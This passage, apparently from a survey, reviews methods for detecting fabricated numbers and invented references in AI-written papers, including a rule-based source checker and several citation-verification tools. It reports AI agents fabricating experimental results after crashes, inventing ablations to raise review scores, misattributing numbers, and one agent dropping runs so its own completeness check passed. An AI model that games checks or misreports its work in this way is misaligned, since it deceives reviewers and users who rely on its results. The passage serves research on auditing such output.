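Using the median makes the score less sensitive to one badly extracted table, but it can also hide one fake. Suppose a paper has four genuine tables with mismatch scores of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7, and a fake with a score of 3.9. The median is 1.5, and it would still be 1.5 if the fake were replaced with a genuine table that scored 1.6. The same applies to every other feature, so the detector would give the paper much the same score with or without the fake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It matters most for unrequested invention, where a model may add a single false result to an otherwise genuine paper.

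A real number in the wrong place is even harder to detect from the table, because its digits came from a genuine computation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that finding the value in an agent's output files is not enough to verify it, since a misattributed number is there too. When the code is available, an investigator can check what each number refers to. *FabScore* describes a coding agent that examines and runs a paper's code to check its numerical results one by one. Human reviewers confirmed 98.6% of the fabrications the agent reported, but this positive predictive value does not show how many it missed.

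## Tracing an agent's reported numbers to its files

An AI agent that runs experiments usually leaves behind code, logs and result files. An investigator with these files can look for the run that produced a reported number instead of judging the number by how it looks. The files can also reveal errors that leave no statistical trace, such as misattributed numbers.

### Reports of work that agents did not do

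*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. This figure is based on ten machine-learning tasks carried out by the coding agent Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of them, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data. With only ten tasks, the agent's true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Often, the agent ran into a crash or a missing software component, then generated plausible results and carried on, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. Human reviewers spotted some cases from the paper alone, such as a random method that scored 0.65 where chance would give about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs found more cases.

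Reviewer feedback can also lead an agent to invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to improve on a published method and writes a paper about the result. When an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a method to measure its effect, the writing agent often made them up, and the review score rose. Explicitly banning invented data did not solve the problem. Giving the agent a structured summary of the real results helped more, but some finished papers still described minor experiments that the system had never run. The reviewer could not detect the fabrication because it read only the manuscript.

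Rates of mismatched results vary widely between more recent agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared 117 agent-written papers with the agents' files and found mismatches in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code from two agent projects and found no misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results.

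### Real numbers in the wrong place

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and told them that every number had to trace to an entry in the logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not completed in 68. Agents presented hard-coded results as computed in only two.

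One agent, Claude Fable 5, left four planned runs out of the script that launched its experiments. It then used that script's list of runs to check whether they had all finished, and the check showed 41 of 41 complete.

The judge graded each submission four times, producing 540 judgments, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed by criterion. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those for hard-coded values. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

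The pass rates depend on the judge. Of 30 sampled submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six, although both rated OpenAI's agents highest.

To find out where wrong numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were either settings or extraction errors, which left 211. Of these, 158 were traceable, meaning that the files gave the same value for the quantity described in the paper. Another 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear at all. Some of those six were quoted from earlier literature, and others were probably calculations that the agent never saved. The sample deliberately included extra claims that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers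 are in the agent's files but belong to something other than what the paper describes.

| Number in the paper | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| Average error over three runs | The error from a single run |
| Overhead factor of 1.57 | A log line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

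An independent audit found the same fault in another system. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, reran the code behind 12 papers by AI Scientist-v2, and seven of the reported scores did not match. In four of the seven, the system had taken the score from a different stage of its experiments. One paper reported 25.39, a number from an ablation study, for a program that scored 22.79. Another paper reported a score below the true one, so a preference for flattering results does not explain every case.

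### Why searching for the value fails

The obvious check is to search the agent's files for the reported number. Suppose a paper says that the proposed method has a mean error of 0.144, and the files contain these entries:

| Entry | Value | Rounds to 0.144? |
|---|---|---|
| results / proposed / mean error | 0.1628 | No |
| results / baseline / mean error | 0.1437 | Yes |
| timing / proposed / step seconds | 0.1442 | Yes |

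The search finds two matches and accepts the claim, although the correct figure is 0.163. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples, this method accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, including those with no source.

Large files also produce matches by chance. If they contain 2,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an arbitrary three-decimal value has an 86% chance of matching at least one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by changing each reported number slightly, for example from 0.8749 to 0.8756. About 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

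This makes the 81% estimate less certain. A number that an agent invented would often match an unrelated entry too, and the annotators would then have labelled it as coming from the wrong source. A match with a line from a timer could easily be a coincidence, though this is unlikely when the match is the baseline's score on the same measure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches came from unrelated lines, but they don't count each kind.

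### How the checker finds a source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It follows fixed rules and does not use a language model.

1. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It records the surrounding text or, for a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
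2. It indexes the numbers in result files and logs, along with their labels. It ignores code, notes and copies of the paper, since a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported value, and discards matches from bulk data such as long lists of raw values.
4. It scores how well each remaining entry's label fits the claim.
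5. It repeats the search and scoring for up to ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report.
6. It certifies the claim if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. Otherwise it abstains.

If C is the set of meaningful words around the claim and E is the set in the entry's label and file path, then

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

Suppose the sentence in the example has 16 meaningful words, including "proposed", "mean" and "error". The baseline entry has four words and shares two of them with the sentence, so its score is 2/√(18 × 16), or 0.118. The timing entry shares one word and scores 0.06. Both are below 0.12, so the checker abstains. If the paper had correctly reported 0.163, the matching entry would have shared three words and scored 0.18, enough to pass this step.

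The score doesn't account for which word belongs to which number. If the sentence also mentioned the baseline among its 16 words, the baseline entry would score 0.18 and the wrong number would pass.

The checker compares each match with decoys, which are values close to the reported one, to guard against coincidence. In one real case, a paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under a label for the same kind of entropy, with a score of 0.38, and no decoy between 0.8739 and 0.8759 scored as high. In a dense grid of similar results, a decoy might have scored equally well, and the checker would have abstained. Using decoys cut the share of deliberately wrong values certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, but it also cut the share of traceable claims certified from 60% to 49%. It did not make certification more accurate on the hand-labelled claims.

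### What certification and abstention mean

The researchers fixed the checker's thresholds before they labelled any claims. The results for all 211 claims are:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 78 | 80 | 158 |
| Wrong source or not found | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| Total | 85 | 126 | 211 |

Certification is good evidence that a number has the right source. Of the 85 certified claims, 78 (92%) were traceable, as were 27 of 29 on submissions that the researchers had set aside for a final test. However, the checker settles only part of a paper, with 23% coverage after correcting for the extra certified claims in the sample.

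The checker's abstention is weak evidence that a number is wrong. People judged 80 of the 126 uncertified claims traceable. Treating every uncertified number as a suspected error would give a detection rate of 87% but a false positive rate of 51%, which would be higher without the extra certified claims. Often the checker had found the right entry, but the entry's score fell just short because the sentence reported several numbers. In other cases, a different entry scored higher.

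A language model makes the opposite trade-off. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable claims but accepted 19 of the 47 claims with the wrong source. Among claims the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 passed both the model and the checker, and 51 of those were traceable. An auditor could therefore accept numbers that pass both and have a person check the rest.

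Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8 to 17% for the other seven agents. Only four of Astra's papers were in this set, because many submissions had files too large to process. The official judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 an integrity score almost as high as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge examined only a few headline results in each paper, so it may have missed problems elsewhere.

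### Invented results inside the files

A number can have a clear source and still be false. An agent could easily save placeholder results in a file with sensible labels after the kind of failure Chen and colleagues describe, and the checker may then certify them. Catching this requires reading the code that wrote the file or rerunning it. Rerunning works only if someone has kept the code, data and settings, and the results don't vary much between runs.

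Agents can make tracing easier by recording sources as they write. In Meng and colleagues' own system, ScientistOne, the writing model links each sentence containing a number to a line in the experiment log. A program confirmed that 627 of 639 numbers matched their lines to within 5%. But the program compares only the values, so a number linked to the wrong run could still pass. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a log that agents can add to but not rewrite, which would preserve evidence of discarded results and revised claims.

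Someone still has to compare the record with the paper, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that experiment-tracking software does not force anyone to do so. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to separate audit agents with access to a full record of the research. When the researchers inserted errors into claims, an audit agent found them with an F1 score of 96.5%. People were nine times as likely to report findings that matched the inserted errors when they had an audit agent as when they had only the paper and code. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to find, particularly if the research agent's records are less complete.

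### Why digit tests have little to find

A misattributed number is a real measurement, so a test for invented digits won't detect it. Arithmetic may occasionally expose the mistake. For example, if a paper lists the errors from three runs and gives one of them as the average, a reader can recalculate the average.

Even if every unsupported number were invented, an average paper would have too few numbers for a digit test to work well. About a quarter of the hand-labelled claims were unsupported. An investigator would need about 180 numbers to detect the digit preferences in the earlier last-digit example if all the numbers were invented. If only a quarter were, the pattern would be a quarter as strong and the test would need about 16 times as many numbers, or 2,900. The 99 papers averaged 147 numbers that the checker could examine.

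## Statistical features of invented references

A reference has too few digits for a digit test, but a program can measure other features, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the year. If these features differ between invented and genuine references, a checker could flag some of the invented ones without consulting a database.

Naser tested this idea on 69,557 references from ten language models without web search. The prompts covered about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Some were requests for the most influential papers on a topic and others for recent advances. Each model received every prompt three times. Naser searched three bibliographic databases for each reference and counted it as fabricated if no record matched closely enough.

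### Short author lists and recent years

Naser's 27 features describe the title, authors, year, journal and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications). They include whether the title contains a colon and whether the journal's name contains the word "International". The table shows the five features that best separated the two groups.

| Feature | Matched a record | Did not match | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
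| Average age of the cited work | 11.7 years | 10.5 years | 0.619 |
| Average length of the author list | 28.6 characters | 21.3 characters | 0.601 |
| Variety of authors' initials | 3.35 | 2.51 | 0.595 |
| Author list includes "et al." | 22% | 5% | 0.584 |
| Average number of authors | 2.07 | 1.81 | 0.580 |

None of these features is much use alone. A rule that flagged every reference without "et al." would catch 95% of the unmatched references, but it would also flag 78% of the matched ones.

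Combining all 27 features works better. Logistic regression, which weights each feature and sums the results, had an AUROC of 0.726. A random forest reached 0.857. Gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, did best at 0.876. The two tree-based methods can use combinations of features. For example, a single author is normal for an old engineering textbook but unusual for a recent biomedical paper.

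Naser trained the classifier on output from nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each model. The average AUROC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. Naser does not report a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. A detector with a similar AUROC can still miss most fakes at a strict threshold, as TAB-AUDIT's results for GPT-5.2 show.

### Most references counted as fabricated were real

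These results depend on how Naser decided which references were fabricated. Each reference received a score for its closest database record:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title overlap + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement).

Title overlap is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80. The next table applies the formula to some hypothetical cases, with year agreement set to 1 if the years match and 0 if they don't.

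| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, all details correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Real paper, subtitle left out | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Real paper, half the authors and the year wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 70 |
| Real paper, all the authors and the year wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Invented paper, title shares half its words with a real one from the same year | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

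All but the first would count as fabricated, although only the last cites a work that does not exist. The second contains no false information. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, uses a stricter rule and does not count a reference as hallucinated merely because authors or a venue are missing.

Of the 29,028 references that Naser counted as fabricated, 58.3% scored from 65 to 79. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of these, and it found that 71 (95%) were real. Allowing for the small sample, the true share is probably between 87% and 98%. The same check also found some real works among references scoring below 65. Including those, about 17,000 of the 29,028 "fabricated" references cite something that exists, though many of them may still be distorted.

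Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. It also changes how the models compare:

| Model | Counted as fabricated below 80 | Counted as fabricated below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
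| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The worst model's rate is five times the best model's at the higher threshold, but only about two and a half times at the lower one. GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth, and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last.

A second problem pushes the rates in the opposite direction. At the threshold of 80, the rate was 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for influential ones. The overall rate should lie between those figures, but it is only 41.7%, probably because the total includes another part of the study, in which the models chose five papers from a list of real ones. If so, at least about 17,000 of the 69,557 references came from such lists, and the 17.4% figure would understate how often the models invent references when they rely on memory.

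Naser also used the scores to sort the unmatched references by type. Only 6.0% scored below 30, the band for outright fabrications, while 31% scored from 50 to 64, which Naser treats as corrupted versions of real titles. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references rather than invent new ones. But an invented title usually shares some words with a real one, so it can also fall into the "corrupted" band, as the last example in the scoring table would. A manual analysis of 100 fabricated citations, cited in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), instead classed 66% as wholly invented and 27% as real references with some details altered. Those 100 had already been identified as fabrications, so real works with small errors were less likely to be among them.

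### How the labels affect the classifier

The classifier learned to predict which references would score below 80, and most of those were real. An AUROC for a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. If A is the AUROC for references that scored 65 to 79 and B is the AUROC for those that scored lower, each compared with the matched references, then

0.583 × A + 0.417 × B = 0.876.

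B cannot be more than 1, so A must be at least 0.79. The classifier therefore rates a reference from the 65–79 band as more suspicious than a matched one at least 79% of the time, although about 95% of the references in that band are real. B, which is closer to what a user wants to know, could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.

The labels and the features also overlap, since authors and year make up 40% of the match score and the classifier's strongest features describe them too. If a model cites a real paper with six authors but names only one, the author overlap may fall, which makes a "fabricated" label more likely. The classifier can also use the short author list as a feature, so it could predict that label without detecting any invention. Naser's matching partly allows for incomplete author lists, which should reduce this effect. The year may cause a similar problem, since many recent papers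 appear as a preprint in one year and in a journal the next.

References copied from the supplied lists could make the task even easier. When the models worked from memory, the prompt required all the authors' names, which discourages "et al.". If the supplied references abbreviated long lists of authors, "et al." would partly be a sign that a model had copied the reference. Naser gives no separate results for references recalled from memory.

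Repeated references may also have inflated the held-out results. Models often cite the same well-known papers, so the training data from nine models already includes many of the genuine references given by the tenth. With 27 features, the classifier could recognise some of them. This would help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5, whose references overlap least with the other models', had one of the lowest AUROCs (0.739). Putting all copies of a title on the same side of the split would remove this problem. Basing the labels on titles alone would remove their overlap with the author and year features.

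### Why author lists go wrong

Other studies also link invented references to unusual author lists, without the same circularity. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked references in 2.5 million scientific papers by title. They measured how unmatched references changed after language models came into use, so that ordinary citation errors would not count as hallucinations. The hallucinated references credited smaller teams than real references did, and their authors were 22.2% less likely to match the profile of any known researcher. The authors who did match were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications than authors credited in comparable real references.

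The order of names was also less typical. In many fields, the last author is a senior researcher who leads the group. Hallucinated references were 12 percentage points less likely to have a last author who was more productive or more cited than the first. These are averages over very large numbers of references, and many genuine papers have two authors of similar standing, so none of these features would justify an accusation about a single reference.

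Authors seem to be the hardest part of a reference for a model to reproduce. Topaz and colleagues examined 7,581 references in which a model had named a real biomedical paper and given a working identifier. The journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in nine models writing references on computer science topics. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model gave the right authors for more than 14% of its references.

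The reason may be how often each detail appears in the training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 computer science papers and compared the answers with the real records. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model reproduced its details. The model could reproduce titles and first authors at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers. Above roughly 1,200 citations, it reproduced records almost word for word. For a less-cited paper, it may produce the first author and then fill in the other authors with names that fit the subject.

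Wrong or missing coauthors are also common in references to real papers. Author features may therefore detect these distorted references as readily as fabricated ones, so a reader still has to search for the work to find out whether it exists.

### Repetition as evidence

A model's answers to repeated requests can provide more information than the text of one reference. If a paper appeared many times in the training data, the model assigns most of the probability to its title and tends to return the same reference each time. An invented title is one of many plausible combinations of words, so another run will probably produce a different one.

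Suppose a model gives a certain reference with probability p each time. The chance that it appears in at least two of three runs is

3p² − 2p³.

For an invented reference with p = 0.05, this is 0.7%. For a real one with p = 0.6, it is 65%.

Naser found a large difference of this kind, both between models and within one model:

| How often the title appeared | Share that matched a record |
|---|---|
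| Given by one model | 16.5% |
| Given by two models | 87.4% |
| Given by three or more models | 95.6% |
| One of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| Two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |

The disagreement between the three chatbots about Kalai's dissertation, for example, was by itself a good reason to doubt all their answers.

The figures probably exaggerate how well repetition works. If they include the papers that models picked from supplied lists, some of the agreement is automatic, because all ten models were choosing from the same few real papers. Naser also compared title strings. If two models recall the same real paper with slightly different wording, it may count as two titles that each appeared once, and both may fall below the threshold for a match. The share of one-off references that cite a real work may therefore be higher than 16.5%.

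A user who discards every reference that appears only once will also lose genuine ones, especially references to obscure papers that a model outputs only occasionally. These may be the most useful suggestions, because a specialist is likely to know the famous papers already.

Agreement between related models is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones, because models from one developer may share training data and therefore mistakes. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano produced, 54% came from both. For most pairs of models, the figure was between 15% and 25%.

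### Asking who wrote the paper

Repeated requests can also test a reference that a model has already given. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model in three separate sessions who wrote the paper.
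2. Have the model estimate the overlap between each pair of author lists, from 0 to 100%.
3. Average the three estimates. A low average suggests that the paper does not exist.

They called this an indirect question. A direct question asks whether the paper exists. They asked it ten times and counted the share of "yes" answers. In one example, a model gave completely different authors each time for a survey called "Communication Complexity and Applications", but could still answer "yes" when asked directly whether the survey existed.

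The researchers tested six models, each on 1,000 computer science titles it had produced, and searched the web for each exact title to decide which were real. For GPT-4, indirect questions had an AUROC of 0.878, slightly below the 0.887 of the best direct question. Indirect questions did better for ChatGPT and for the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds of question gave the best result for every model, but neither kind worked well for the weakest ones.

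The method can also flag real papers. A model may be able to reproduce a paper's title but not its authors, and the results of Topaz and colleagues suggest that this is common. All six models are now several generations old, so the AUROCs are mainly of historical interest. Asking a model with web search who wrote a paper is a way of looking it up.

Chen and colleagues later looked for signs of invention inside the model. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, process its own references and recorded its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these states to predict whether each field of a reference was wrong. Probes trained and tested on the same field had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92. When tested on a different field, they scored between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. A probe that detects wrong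 authors is therefore almost no help in finding a false title. These results are evidence against a single internal signal that a reference is fake. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which an editor with a finished manuscript does not have.

Some newer models decline to answer when they might otherwise invent a reference, but not consistently. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests, explaining that it could not give reliable details. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated.

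### Errors that stay the same

Consistency checks fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. If an invented reference has a 95% chance of appearing in each run, it will appear in at least two of three runs 99% of the time. A user who relies on repetition would be more confident in that reference than in many real papers.

Agrawal and colleagues found errors like this in GPT-4's answers. The model generated the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", which does not exist. GPT-4 was asked three times who wrote it and each time gave Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title about exploratory data analysis, two of three answers gave John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. Each title is similar enough to a famous work that the model repeatedly gave the names of those who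 wrote that work.

Many invented references contain real parts. Niimi traced one fake marketing paper's journal, some of its authors and the first words of its title to real sources. Niimi also found that GPT-4.1 could merge two highly cited papers if their titles and authors were similar. The model may produce the same mixture repeatedly because both papers are so common in its training text.

Different models can share an error if they learned from the same text. Zhao and colleagues report that a growing number of non-existent works have entries in Google Scholar because published papers cite them. If later models learn those references, several could produce the same fake reference, so their agreement would not prove that the reference is real. Topaz and colleagues found little sign of this in the models they tested.

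### Lists of real papers chosen by a model

A whole reference list offers more evidence than a single entry, because the works on it are related to one another. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) tested whether these relationships reveal that a language model chose the references. For each of 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021, they gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper contained.

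The researchers drew each list as a graph, with a point for every paper and a line wherever one paper cites another. They measured how many connections the papers had and how tightly they clustered. For a paper with d connections, the clustering coefficient is

C = 2e / (d(d − 1)),

where e is the number of lines between the papers it connects to. If a paper cites five works, there are ten possible lines between those works. If four of them exist, C is 0.4. A list of unrelated papers would have a value close to zero.

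The human reference lists and GPT-4o's had very similar graphs. A random forest using measurements of these graphs distinguished the two kinds of list with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It distinguished GPT-4o's lists from randomly chosen papers in the same field with 93% accuracy, so the measurements can detect a list whose papers are only loosely related.

The titles were more informative. Mobini and colleagues converted each title into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for titles with similar meanings. They also trained graph neural networks, which combine each paper's numbers with those of the papers it connects to. They repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

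| Information and method | GPT-4o or human | Claude Sonnet 4.5 or human |
|---|---|---|
| Graph structure, random forest | 61% | 54% |
| Graph structure, best neural network | 58% | 50% |
| Title embeddings, random forest | 83% | 77% |
| Title embeddings, best neural network | 94% | 95% |

When the researchers replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to chance, which confirms that the meaning of the titles matters. Some of the difference is common to both models. Neural networks trained on GPT-4o's lists and tested on Claude's were 68% to 80% accurate, well above chance but far below their accuracy on lists from the model they were trained on.

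Mobini and colleagues did not establish what the networks detect in the titles. They may detect known biases in how models choose references. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models favoured highly cited and recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals. Naser found that between 77% and 92% of the models' matched references were free to read, compared with about half of all scientific papers. The preference for prominent work also affects references that pass every check. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in papers with hallucinated ones were by more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers.

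GPT-4o's hindsight could also have helped the networks recognise its lists. About 6% of its suggestions were published after the paper meant to cite them. Even among earlier works, the model could favour those that later became famous, whereas the original authors did not know which would. A model that helps to write a new paper has much less hindsight, so its lists may be harder to recognise.

Before drawing the graphs, the researchers removed every suggested reference they could not match to a record in SciSciNet, a large database of scientific papers. Their method therefore detects that a machine chose the references, not that it invented any. It could flag a researcher who asked a model for suggestions and then read every paper. It would also miss a fake in a list otherwise compiled by hand, because a nonexistent work has no record and so never appears in the graph.

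## Checking references against bibliographic databases

Determining whether a cited work exists requires an outside record, because the wording of a reference can only raise suspicion. Many programs now compare reference lists with bibliographic databases, and some conferences use these programs to screen submissions. The main difficulty is deciding how to treat a reference that partly matches a record.

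### From a reference list to a verdict

Most checkers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Extract each reference from the paper, usually a PDF.
2. Split it into fields, such as title, authors, venue, year and identifier.
3. Search several databases for the closest records. Common choices are Crossref, which registers DOIs, DBLP, which covers computer science, and the general indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
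4. Compare the titles approximately.
5. Compare the authors, year, venue and identifier.
6. Send doubtful cases to a web search or a person.

A mistake in the first two steps can make a genuine reference look fake, because the checker then searches for the wrong title or authors. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) compares three ways of splitting references for its checker, CiteTracer. Fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a language model that reread the same text. Showing the model an image of the reference as well raised its accuracy on titles from 96.5% to 98.5%.

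CiteTracer starts with the sources that take the fewest resources to search. It looks in a store of references it has already verified, then follows any links in the reference being checked, then queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as the evidence confirms the reference.

A checker has to compare titles approximately because genuine references vary in hyphens, spelling and subtitles. Kim and colleagues give the example of "Attention Is All You Want", a corruption of "Attention Is All You Need". Both titles are 25 characters long, including spaces, and their first 21 characters match, a similarity of 84%. A checker that requires 80% similarity would accept the false title. Requiring 90% would reject it, but would also reject many genuine references that leave out a subtitle.

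### One distorted reference

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 faulty references that the company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. One of them cites a real paper about MuSR, a reasoning test for language models. The reference gives the venue as EMNLP 2023, but the paper appeared at ICLR 2024. It also leaves out two of the paper's five authors and adds someone who did not write it.

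The AtomGPT reference checker, which *Hallucination Detector* evaluates, scores a reference against its closest record as

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue,

where each part runs from 0 to 100. The title matches exactly and scores 100. Three of the four cited authors are in the record, so authors score 75. The venue is wrong, but approximate comparison can still find some similarity between two venue names. Suppose it scores 14, as it did for one NeurIPS fake with the same title and author scores. The total is 60 + 18.75 + 2.1 = 80.85.

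| Lowest score that counts as verified | Verdict on the MuSR reference |
|---|---|
| 75 | Verified |
| 80 (the tool's setting) | Verified |
| 85 | Partial match, which a person should check |

The result is fragile even at the tool's own setting, because a venue score of 8 or less would bring the total below 80. If the extraction step had missed the venue, the total would have risen to 93.75, because the tool substitutes the title score for any missing field.

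The weights are part of the problem. Across the 100 NeurIPS references, the average title score was 62, but the average author score was 8 among the 78 with extracted authors. Fabricated references often have a title close to that of a real paper but none of its authors. If authors counted for 60% and the title for 25%, the MuSR reference would score 72 and go to a person for review. That change would also penalise genuine references with badly extracted author lists.

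With its original weights, the tool rated 66 of the 100 references as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and six as verified. It had extracted no authors for two of the six, so a plausible title counted in place of authors. The test included no genuine references, so it can't measure how often the tool wrongly flags them.

### Several faults in one reference

Ansari classified each NeurIPS reference by a main fault and a second one. The main fault was complete invention in 66 references, changes to a real reference in 27, the identifier of a different paper in four, unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname" in two, and a plausible but non-existent title in one. The most common second faults were a plausible but non-existent title (63 references) and a mismatched identifier (29).

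All 100 references combined several faults partly because of Ansari's coding scheme, in which a single coder assigned two categories to each reference. For 50 of the 66 wholly invented references, the second fault was a plausible title, which is hardly a separate fault when the whole reference is invented.

Extra faults, such as a mismatched identifier, make a fabricated reference easier to catch, provided that the checker compares every field with the same record. For example, one reference cites a supposed paper on video annotation called "Mineclip". The title and authors are invented, but the identifier leads to a real paper on the preprint server arXiv. A checker that tests only whether the link works would accept this reference, but one that compares the real paper's title with the cited title would reject it.

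A web search can create the opposite problem, making a fake reference look real because another paper cites it. Ansari traced one invented computer vision paper to the reference list of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. A search that found the uncorrected version would match the invented paper's title and authors exactly. The checker needs to find the work itself or a trustworthy record of it, not just another citation.

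### HALLMARK's results

HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues' benchmark of 2,526 references, covers 14 types of error. Some, such as a DOI that leads nowhere or a year in the future, can be detected with one check. Others, such as a real title with another paper's authors, require comparing several fields. The hardest include titles that differ from a real one by a word or two, and entirely invented references with realistic details. The researchers found 11 of these types in documented cases and added three that they thought checkers might miss.

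The table gives results for the main test set, which has 606 fakes and 513 genuine references.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unaided | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1, unaided | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, unaided | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database tools | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater (fixed rules) | 82.0% | 5.1% |
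| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

A DOI lookup misses most fakes because many references have no DOI and a working DOI may belong to another paper. Language models without database access judged each reference from memory and did worst on details that require exact knowledge. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of the references with swapped authors, compared with 99% for bibtex-updater, which looks up the authors.

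The models' false positive rates are also unstable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, on the same test set. In a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%, but also lowered its detection rate from 91% to 72%. The models' ranking hardly changed with the prompt, so it is more reliable than any single rate.

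### Why database access kept false alarms high

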